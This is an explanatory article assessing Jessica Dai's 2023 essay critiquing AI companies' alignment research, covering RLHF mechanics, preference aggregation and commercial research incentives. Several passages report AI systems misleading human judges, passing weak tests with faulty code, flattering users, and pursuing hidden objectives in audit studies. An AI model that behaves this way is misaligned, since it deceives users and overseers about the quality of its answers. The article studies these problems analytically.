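# Jessica Dai's "The Artificiality of Alignment" and its critique of AI companies' alignment research

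## What the essay argues and the debate it entered

*The Artificiality of Alignment* is a 2023 essay by Jessica Dai, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals or values that its designers intend. The essay examines alignment research at AI companies, particularly OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both companies present this research partly as protection against a future catastrophe. Dai contends that it mostly solves the much older problem of building a product that people will pay for.

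Dai first published *The Artificiality of Alignment* in Reboot, an online publication about technology and society that she and Jasmine Sun founded in 2020. The essay came out no earlier than mid-July 2023, because it mentions Llama 2, a language model that Meta released that month. The Gradient, a magazine about artificial intelligence founded by researchers at Stanford's AI laboratory, reprinted it on 7 October 2023. The reprint probably reached more people who build AI systems than the original did.

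Dai came to the subject from algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people. Her undergraduate research at Brown University focused on it, and she said then that she was also interested in robustness and interpretability, two topics that AI safety researchers consider part of their field. She spent a year on Brown's Socially Responsible Computing programme, which she told Reboot had shaped how she thought about the publication. In *State of Play*, Sun recalls that Dai edited the newsletter while working full-time and doing machine-learning research, before she left for Berkeley. Dai therefore knew the technical side of the field well, though she did not belong to the community that worries about extinction.

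### The dispute of 2023

That community made its concerns unusually public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter whose signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In their Stanford lecture *Alignment*, Moore and Gottlieb quote the letter shortly after a much older warning from Alan Turing, who expected machines to take control at some stage. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe is usually called existential risk,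 or "x-risk".

Researchers in AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of the workers who label data, responded within days of the March letter. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a well-known 2021 critique of large language models, argued that the harms worth regulating were already happening and came from identifiable companies. Others objected that the people warning of extinction never explained how AI would cause it, relied on poor analogies with nuclear weapons, and presented speculation as certainty. Some added that the wealthy worry about extinction because it is one of the few AI harms that would also affect them. People also disagreed about how money was divided between the two camps.

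In August 2023, The Conversation's *What is 'AI alignment'?* made the complaint about alignment by name. Its subtitle said that Silicon Valley's favourite approach to AI safety misses the real issues, which the article identified as bias, misuse and labour. The European Union was drafting AI legislation and the British government was preparing an AI safety summit, so the choice of which risks to prioritise had practical consequences.

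### What "alignment" means

Researchers have never agreed on how much "alignment" covers. *Positive AI* (2023) describes a field that aims at systems "aligned with human values and intent", and traces the question to the principal-agent problem in economics and law, which is how to get an agent, such as an employee, to serve the interests of the person who hired them. Other writers have replaced values and intent with standards, wants, motives, preferences or goals. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey from the same month as the Gradient reprint, lists the field's four objectives as robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It includes governance as well as training, and describes this breadth as deliberate because the term's boundaries are vague. The question was still open in June 2026, when *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) appeared.

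Dai relies on a narrower notion, intent alignment, which Paul Christiano, a former leader of OpenAI's alignment team, defined in 2018. An AI system is aligned with a person in this sense if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. The definition does not require competence. An assistant who books the wrong flight because she misheard the date is still trying to do what her employer wants, and an AI system that made the same sort of mistake could still be aligned. The definition also does not require the person's wishes to be good, so a system that faithfully helped a fraudster could be aligned too.

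### The argument, step by step

Dai writes in flowing prose and does not number her steps. Put in order, they run as follows.

1. The people who align AI are private companies. Dai takes a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for whom aligned systems share the aims of the people building them, and asks who those people are. In 2023 they were above all OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies owned the most powerful models and, in Dai's view, took "superintelligence" (AI well beyond human ability) more seriously in public than other vendors did.

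2. Companies must sell products. Whatever else OpenAI pursues, Dai expects revenue to remain "at least a complementary objective" in its decisions. She cites the customer testimonials on its website, Anthropic's product pages and Anthropic's repeated fund-raising. She also doubts that the companies' legal forms restrain them much. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but only its stockholders could sue it for neglecting the public, and OpenAI's cap on investors' profits stood at 100 times the investment. She calls this pursuit of revenue beside a safety mission the "financial sidequest".

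3. Intent alignment makes the problem technically tractable. Once the goal is a system that tries to do what a person wants, engineers can make at least partial progress towards it. They can do so because the definition takes the person's intent as known, clear and uncontested, and leaves aside the case in which the person means harm.

4. The resulting methods suit products. Dai has in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI model makes the comparisons by reference to written principles. She likens both to the focus groups that companies use in marketing. Values for a generally useful chatbot, she argues, are easier to specify than values that would prevent a catastrophe, and a rough average of people's judgements is easier to obtain than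 a fair way of handling their disagreements.

5. Therefore the public cannot rely on those who stand to gain most from widespread AI to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Two separate arguments support this conclusion. The first is that a company that profits from selling AI has a conflict of interest, which makes it a poor choice as the only judge of whether AI is safe. People apply the same reasoning to drug makers and airlines, and it holds even if the company's research is excellent. The second, technical argument is that the research itself aims at the wrong target. This argument makes the essay distinctive, but it is also the easier of the two to attack.

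The argument's weak point is the move from the fourth step to the conclusion, because a method can both suit a product and prevent disaster, just as reliable brakes both sell cars and stop crashes. Dai grants that OpenAI and Anthropic might manage both tasks, but says that their incentives make failure plausible. She says only that it is "a bit too coincidental" that the main research directions are so good for building products. That coincidence is a reason to look harder, but it doesn't show that the methods fail. To go beyond suspicion, she needs her claim that preference training (her two methods taken together) changes how a chatbot sounds but not its underlying capabilities. If that claim is wrong, she loses most of her technical case, though the companies' conflict of interest remains.

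In the last part, Dai adds that catastrophe would require people to hand consequential decisions to algorithms, and that warnings about AI's immense power encourage them to do so. She calls such warnings "critihype", criticism that spreads exaggerated claims about the technology it criticizes.

### What Dai concedes

Dai's sharp tone can obscure how much she concedes. She calls the models useful and powerful, sees nothing intrinsically wrong with building products, and accepts helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, the qualities Anthropic trains for, as reasonable aims for a chatbot. She does not ask OpenAI or Anthropic to stop their work, or say that people in companies or universities should give up alignment research. Nor does she claim that its problems are easy or not worth pursuing, or that its methods will never help with concrete harms.

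Dai offers a cynical reading of OpenAI's reasons for building superintelligence, which is that it wants to make money. But she says she does not believe most of its staff are there only to get rich, and she calls their interest in the work genuine. Her complaint is about the organisation, whose objectives can differ from those of everyone in it. She finds Anthropic's case for building powerful models "more measured", since it rests on the need to study such models to understand their risks.

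Dai's most important concession for the dispute of 2023 is that many of her supposed opponents, people who fear extinction, strongly criticize the two companies and share her worry about their product orientation. She notes that some also doubt that preference training reaches the capabilities they fear. She was right. *AI Safety Newsletter #18*, from the Center for AI Safety, which issued the one-sentence statement on extinction, said that RLHF "faces fundamental limitations". It noted that people's preferences differ and that the method trains a model to earn the approval of whoever happens to give feedback. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post from March 2023 by someone who thought the danger real and the problem solvable, judged the existing research "very much not on track". In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI,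 recounts how friends in the same circles asked him how he could defend the company's existence after it had helped to draw Google into a race.

### How far the technical case reaches

Dai says that her evidence about methods concerns RLHF and Constitutional AI. In her fifth note, she defers discussion of three other branches of safety research: interpretability, which studies how models work inside; robustness, which concerns good performance on unusual or hostile inputs; and monitoring, which she describes as checking that new inputs are not malicious. She considers the technical work in these areas substantively different from "values alignment", but wonders how anyone could define robustness or monitoring without first deciding what good behaviour is.

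This is a fair way to limit a magazine essay, but the main text does not always keep to the limit. Dai refers to "the major alignment research directions", which a reader who follows the survey *AI Alignment* would take to include robustness and interpretability, two of its four objectives for the field. Her argument does not address either one. A company could have a weak method for shaping a chatbot's answers and still do valuable work on detecting when a model deceives its users.

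Dai devotes only one line to superalignment, the programme that OpenAI announced in July 2023 to align systems much smarter than people, partly by having AI do the research. In her tenth and last note, she remarks drily that OpenAI must think AI capable enough to solve alignment on its own. Reading the essay as an attack on superalignment would therefore also overstate it.

Her proposals are less developed than her criticism. She points to disciplines that have long studied how groups delegate decisions, from economics and political science to Black studies, and to the experience of activists and civil society organisations, but she doesn't say what alignment researchers should do differently. Some of her later work is more concrete. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024, listed in the ML Anthology index), which she wrote with Eve Fleisig, takes up a subject from one of the essay's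 notes, how to combine preferences when people disagree. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a system for the public to report problems with a specific deployed AI system, so that patterns emerge as reports accumulate.

### What separates it from the usual complaint

Dai partly shares the usual complaint that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as bias or exploitation. She opens by saying that public debate muddles speculative danger with present harm, and that alignment research seems under-equipped for suffering that is "widespread, concrete, and acute". Critics usually stop there, and defenders of the AI labs can readily answer that extinction would be worse than any of these harms, so even a small chance of it justifies the attention.

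That answer does not rebut Dai, because she also argues that the laboratories' research is badly suited to preventing extinction. She is sceptical of the extinction scenarios, but this argument does not depend on her scepticism, and readers who think the danger grave have the most reason to care whether the research addresses it. She also sees present and future harms as connected. In her view, studies of algorithms in courts and hospitals, which safety researchers might dismiss as local, show how institutions come to depend on automated decisions, and anyone hoping to prevent a larger disaster needs that knowledge.

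Few people have replied to the essay directly, and most of the evidence for and against Dai's claims comes from people who were not writing about her. Two readers commented on the Reboot version. One thanked Dai for the overview, and the other doubted that anyone could solve alignment while more than one human desires power. Belshaw recommended the essay in a short notice, *AIs and alignment with human values*, and likened people who fear AI to the cryptocurrency enthusiasts who imagined everything on a blockchain. When someone posted extracts on a forum used by safety researchers, a commenter objected that a sufficiently capable system would take over without anyone's trust or consent.

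## Whether preference training makes a chatbot good or only makes it sound good

Dai's technical case depends on what preference training changes in a model. Her outline of the procedure is sound, but it differs from the companies' papers in some details, a few of which affect her argument.

### How the training works

A chatbot starts as a base model, which has learned to predict the next word across a vast body of text. A base model can answer questions, but it may also reply with more questions or with abuse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help turn its base model GPT-3 into an assistant. The contractors first wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request, which gave OpenAI pairwise comparisons. Finally, OpenAI trained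 the model to give the kind of answer the contractors had ranked highly.

Forty people cannot judge every answer during that last step, so a preference model stands in for them. This second network takes a request and an answer and produces a single score, r. Engineers fit it to the comparisons with this formula:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a person would choose a. If a scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. Engineers adjust the preference model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding ten to every score would not change them. This is why a high score can show that a response is better than the alternatives but not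 that it is good.

The chatbot then writes answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a limit on this process, the chatbot could find odd answers that score well only because the preference model was not trained on anything like them. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot drifts from the model it started as. OpenAI measured the drift from the version trained to imitate the contractors, not from the base model. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a penalty so small that they suspected it was unnecessary.

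Dai says that for Claude an AI, not a person, makes the comparisons. That was half true of the first published version of the method. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model judge which of two answers was less harmful, but they kept people's judgements of helpfulness and trained one preference model on both. They also added an earlier stage in which the model criticised and rewrote its own answers. Asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, it first recommended an app, then noted that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and rewrote its answer as a refusal. Dai attributes this criticism to the preference model, but that model only produces scores.

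Dai could have said more about how the companies treated honesty, the third item in "helpful, harmless and honest" (HHH). In the RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues say they did not focus explicitly on honesty because they expected other techniques to work better for it than human feedback. OpenAI put helpfulness first during training, then asked its contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because its researchers "really care about" those.

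### Whose values

Dai asks why the companies chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" (HHH) and whose idea of those qualities they used. Anthropic's researchers picked the three words because they were "simple and memorable", according to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which calls them subtle and ambiguous. For RLHF, Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. For Constitutional AI, its researchers wrote roughly ten principles in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way, and said that a wider group should redo them.

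OpenAI's researchers had already raised Dai's objection against their own work in March 2022. Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", they named three groups: the contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia; the researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions; and OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but usually only one of them judged each comparison, so the researchers could not see where contractors disagreed. The researchers also warned that the average preference may be a poor guide when a text mainly affects a minority.

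If 60% of raters prefer answer a and 40% prefer b, the formula's best-fitting score gap is about 0.41, because σ(0.41) is roughly 0.6. One hesitant rater who chose a six times out of ten would produce the same gap, so nobody can tell from the scores whether the public is divided or unsure. Training then pushes the chatbot towards a for everyone, including the 40% who prefer b.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, distinguish predicting how people would judge new answers from combining judgements that conflict. They say researchers have worked almost exclusively on prediction. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has dealt with conflicting preferences for decades. Its results need adapting because raters, unlike voters ranking a fixed list of candidates, see only a few of an endless range of answers,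 and the preference model must score answers that nobody has judged. Dai's essay had cited Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, which proves that no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Dai and Fleisig call it naive to conclude that direct public input is hopeless, since the conditions worth insisting on depend on the decision.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues examined how other researchers handle this question. They quote Dai on financial incentives and date her essay to 2025. Of the 94 alignment papers they read, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% did not say whose values they meant.

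The 82% figure describes research that builds on preference training better than it describes alignment research as a whole. Smart and colleagues started from four heavily cited papers, including the one that introduced HHH and both companies' RLHF papers. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite the four, and kept those that treated value alignment as central. All four starting papers are about preference training or laid the groundwork for it, so papers that cite them were likely to use preferences too.

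The annotators also disagreed often. Two of them read each paper, and Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the percentages in their table average about 70%. Annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing. Agreement was higher on the three headline questions, between 75% and 87%. Even so, Cohen's kappa was only 0.22 on whether a paper defines values, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. I trust the direction of these results more than the exact numbers.

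The companies have not moved far from HHH either. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents behind six families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The developers all still aimed at some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. They rarely explained what should happen when these aims conflict, and often left unclear who had chosen them.

Someone who fears extinction could accept all this without changing their mind. People who disagree about abortion or immigration can still agree that they don't want an AI system to seize the power grid. In a 2023 paper that Smart and colleagues quote, OpenAI researchers likewise assumed that they could avoid the worst outcomes without first settling hard questions about human values. This reply seems right to me about catastrophe. Whose values a chatbot reflects matters a great deal for fairness, but the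 harder problem in preventing disaster is getting a model to keep to values that almost everyone shares.

### What a ranking leaves out

Comparisons can mislead even when every rater agrees. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give an example in which a model faces three requests that it cannot tell apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. These numbers satisfy the example's conditions:

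| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on request 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on request 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on request 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Ranking points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Each strategy gets two points for ranking first on a request, one for second and none for last. A wins with 4 points, although C, which never comes first but never fails, is worth more in total. If C were worth 0.6 on every request, the rankings would stay the same, but its total would fall to 1.8 and A would be the best choice. Someone who sees only the rankings therefore can't tell whether A or C is best, however cleverly they count the points.

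This points system is the Borda count, an old voting rule. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) reports, from earlier work, that fitting a preference model with the sigmoid formula produces the same ordering if the model is free to assign any scores. The "voters" in the example are requests, not people, so the loss does not come from human disagreement.

Zhao and colleagues then prove a general limit on methods that learn only from rankings. They treat a model as having m abilities before preference training, which only teaches it when to use each one. They also assume that possible requests far outnumber both the abilities and the distinctions the model can draw between requests. For any such method, there is then some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of m. Unlimited, error-free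 comparisons do not remove the shortfall.

The theorem guarantees that a bad case exists, but it doesn't show that harmlessness is one. It also assumes that raters never waver. If they waver exactly as the sigmoid formula describes, how often they do so reveals how strongly they prefer one answer, and earlier researchers showed that training can then find the best model. Zhao and colleagues doubt that real raters follow the formula so closely. As a remedy, they suggest adding direct ratings of quality to the comparisons, since even a small number would prevent most of the loss.

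The paper's practical concern is reasoning. For each of 50 mathematics and logic questions, its experiment paired a correct answer in which the model backtracked to check itself with a correct answer that went straight to the solution. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the rater in place of humans, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. By contrast, the paper counts safety training among RLHF's successes. It therefore supports Dai's view that comparisons are crude, but not her suspicion that they are the wrong tool for safety.

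### Surface and substance

Dai's more serious charge is that preference training produces a chatbot that only "sounds good". She says this without qualification in the main text of The Gradient version. In a footnote she is more precise, granting that the training changes the model itself, but only towards text that sounds helpful, harmless and honest. The footnote's claim is the one worth testing, because reinforcement learning adjusts the network that produces the answers rather than just filtering its output.

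Dai's own evidence is thin. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student with the initial M. One named her "Mei Ling" and the other "Mei Chen", and both made her shy, studious and resentful of her parents' expectations. Dai reports one answer from each chatbot, with no comparison to students of other backgrounds or to a model without preference training. The stereotype was also visible in the answers, so the test does not show that polite output conceals a model's biases. At most, it shows that training a chatbot to avoid slurs leaves subtler stereotypes in place.

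Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested that idea in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave language models matching texts in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the speaker. In hypothetical murder trials, the models chose a death sentence for about 28% of the African American English speakers and 23% of the standard American English speakers. When asked openly about Black people, the models gave much more favourable descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved the open answers but left the covert prejudice, as Dai suspected. The models tested are now several generations old.

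Anthropic had already found a small example of the problem in its own preference model. One test question was how American presidential elections work. The honest answer admitted ignorance and suggested a web search, while the dishonest one was fluent and detailed but gave the wrong number of electors. The preference model scored the dishonest answer much higher. Bai and colleagues noted that people had written both answers, so neither resembled the model's training examples. They also noted that the model chose correctly on 86% of the full set of such questions. But they concluded more generally that people giving feedback stop penalising errors once the errors are subtle enough.

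For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge the models' output from before and after RLHF. Judges had three minutes for a passage and ten for a program. RLHF raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers became barely more correct. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% on the passages and from 30% to 48% on the programs. The question-answering model had learned to invent convincing statistics and to argue consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original model often contradicted itself.

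This is the clearest experimental support for Dai's phrase, though the models had only 7 billion parameters and the judges had little time. In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, and the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve the substance of an answer if the reward measured it.

OpenAI had the same problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy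 in check. Trial users had liked the update, though some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. By this account, preference training both restrained flattery and caused it, depending on whose approval the company rewarded.

The trial users were not unusual. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers about personal conflicts left people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet they rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trains on such ratings will get a chatbot that sounds good to the user and gives worse advice.

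### Whether good behaviour carries over

None of this proves that training changes only how a chatbot sounds. Safety depends on how a model behaves in situations unlike those it trained on, and Anthropic has since found that some training carries over to them. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although advising someone is very different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

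Dai would have predicted that last result, but the others are hard to reconcile with the strong form of her claim. They give less support to the methods she criticised, because they came from training on documents and stories rather than on comparisons between two answers. Whether good behaviour carries over seems to depend on what the model learns from. Dai was right to doubt that good answers in ordinary conversation would guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, but wrong if she meant that no such training could produce it.

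Companies also no longer rely on preferences alone. According to Zhao and colleagues, the greatest recent gains in reasoning came from rewards based on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. The essay does not discuss this kind of training, in which an answer that fails the check gets no reward, however good it sounds. But a model can still learn to pass a weak check with a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues used an automatic programming reward based on the two simplest tests for each problem, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. A computer can seldom check whether advice is honest or a moral judgement is sound, so companies still need a person or another model to judge which answer is better.

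## Whether commercial incentives decide what alignment research gets done

Companies adopted preference training whether or not they said they feared superintelligence. Meta said it built Llama 2 to help researchers, but it trained the model with the same kind of methods as OpenAI and Anthropic, and presented those methods as a way to close the gap with its rivals' closed models. Dai mentions this only in a note to her essay in The Gradient, but it is some of her best evidence that it's not a coincidence that alignment methods also make good products.

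### What the claim could mean

Money might bias individual researchers, so that someone who holds shares in an AI company is too quick to judge its models safe. Dai largely disclaims this, since she distinguishes the organisation's aims from those of its staff. Money might instead affect which methods get developed, if researchers propose many ideas in good faith and the company gives staff and chips to the ones that improve its product. Money might also affect which harms go unstudied, because a company gains little by publishing evidence that its chatbot is addictive or gives poor medical advice.

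Dai's remark about coincidence applies best to the selection of methods. She writes that alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise", and even the people doing the work might not recognize it as product development. She comes close to the claim about unstudied harms when she compares AI companies with social media platforms. The platforms did the bare minimum of content moderation because of revenue, and she expects the makers of general-purpose models to restrict their models as little as possible for the same reason.

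### What the companies published

The most detailed count of company research, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), is now two years old. It covers 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts the papers into eleven areas and assesses whether research in each area would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

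| Area | Papers | Share | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Chatbots that are more helpful and less likely to offend |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Mostly indirect: better understanding of models, easier hiring |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Products that customers can use where errors are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Evidence for regulators and the public |
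| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Little, with some risk of alarm and legal liability |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% | Little, except the chance to deploy riskier models |
| Five other areas | 10 | 13% | Varies |

Human feedback, the largest area, also has the clearest commercial benefit, as Dai would expect. But it covers more than the methods she criticises. It includes debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges, and other techniques that were years from use in any product. Dai also sets aside interpretability and robustness, which together account for 29 papers, almost as many as human feedback. Her argument therefore leaves out more than a third of the safety research these companies published.

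Commercial incentives don't easily explain interpretability research, because customers seldom notice it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than ordinary corporate incentives. They also list ways interpretability could help a company commercially, such as attracting talented staff. But one can find a business reason for almost any research, which makes the commercial explanation hard to test.

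The count also omits research the companies did not publish. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and a company may withhold it to keep competitors from using it. If so, more safety work serves products than the published papers show.

Model organisms of misalignment offer a better test. These are models that researchers deliberately build to show bad behaviour, such as deception, so they can study it and test remedies. The research does little to improve a company's products. It could encourage regulation, and a company that knows about a fault is more likely to be found negligent if the fault later causes harm. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to keep neglecting the area, though they thought Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered it, might be an exception.

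Two of the three companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published research that their commercial incentives seemed to discourage. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models on bad answers in narrow subjects and traced why the models then misbehaved much more widely. These papers don't establish how large this area of research has become.

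A newer count uses categories too broad to settle the question. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to sort publications by title into safety, capabilities and other work. The safety share had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. Readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate website, which Finke had not searched, and that companies rarely publish their work on making models more capable. Because that work is missing from the total, publications can't show what share of a company's research is about safety.

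### Which harms go unstudied

Research on how AI affects people after its release is scarce at both companies and universities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They then searched all the papers for high-risk topics, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

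Universities have no chatbot to protect, so profit alone can't explain why so few people study these harms. Companies even devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability, 16% against 12%. The individual topics are more revealing than the total. Dividing the counts by each group's output gives these shares:

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Share of company output | Share of university output |
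|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Sycophancy, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 6 | 16 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their research as universities did to factual and coding errors, the faults most likely to drive customers away. They devoted less than half as large a share to medicine and misinformation. One would expect this pattern if usefulness guided their choices. But both groups did almost no research on sycophancy and addiction, where the commercial conflict of interest is greatest.

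Universities may neglect this research partly because they lack the data. Only the companies have records of how millions of people use their chatbots, and Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies have good reason to keep those records private because they fear lawsuits and competitors. If companies avoid a subject and outsiders can't study it, commercial influence could be larger than a small gap between company and university research suggests.

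Strauss and colleagues blame concern about existential risk as well as commerce. They argue that people who worry about extinction tend to locate the danger in the model itself, so they test models in the laboratory and pay less attention to how businesses use them. This complicates Dai's account. If researchers neglect medical errors because they think extinction matters more, removing the profit motive would not change their priorities. The study offers no way to separate the effects of this belief from those of commercial incentives.

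The numbers from Strauss and colleagues are also rough, so small differences between the groups deserve little weight. They used an OpenAI model to help decide which papers concerned safety, and they found the high-risk topics by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. That search could miss a paper on emotional dependence that never used a word such as "addictive". They acknowledge that their data seem to lack OpenAI's main 2022 paper on RLHF.

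Anthropic has since done more of the research they found missing. Its *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that studies how Claude affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships. In March 2026 the company published what nearly 81,000 users said about their hopes and fears for AI, and it has released data for outside researchers. The team also uses its findings to improve Anthropic's products, so this research has a commercial use too.

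### When a safety score measures capability

A company can appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how often this could happen. They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Using principal component analysis, they gave each model a single capability score, the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differed most. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

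Two of the benchmarks measure how well a model satisfies human preferences. On MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and on Chatbot Arena, users vote between two anonymous chatbots. MT-Bench had a 78.7% correlation with capability and Chatbot Arena had 62.1%, where 100% would mean an identical ranking. By comparison, tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that the preference benchmarks largely measure capability.

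That comparison somewhat overstates the overlap, because it compares correlations with a combined score to correlations between single tests. The combined score captured 70.8% of the variation across the twelve tests, so a typical test should correlate with it at about 84%, the square root of 0.708. By that standard, MT-Bench is close to an ordinary capability test, and Chatbot Arena is further from one.

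Neither figure shows a motive. People prefer correct and well-written answers, so more capable models would win more votes even if their developers had no commercial motive. The danger is that a developer presents general progress as progress on safety, whether or not it means to mislead, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

Ren and most of his co-authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, which takes the danger of extinction seriously, but they record the complaint that alignment has become "business alignment", the work of satisfying preferences about code completion, summaries and copy editing. They list this among "dubious intuitive arguments" on both sides, because they want measurements to settle such disputes. But the complaint resembles their own finding that a laboratory can raise its alignment scores without making anything safer.

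Some problems do not shrink as models improve. Sycophancy got worse as capability increased (a correlation of −66.8%), and scores on three common bias tests barely correlated with capability. Companies therefore cannot count on better models to remove bias, yet Strauss and colleagues found ethics and bias research far more prominent at universities than at companies. This is stronger evidence than the preference benchmarks that commercial incentives affect which research gets done, because ordinary product development would leave this work undone.

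### Where preference training came from

The best reply to Dai is that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed RLHF as a safety technique, at a time when neither organisation sold a chatbot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, described using it to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Christiano later defined intent alignment, and another co-author, Dario Amodei, co-founded Anthropic.

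On this view, RLHF spread because it made machines follow human wishes, which helps both safety and sales. That explains why the two overlap without assuming that anyone corrupted the research.

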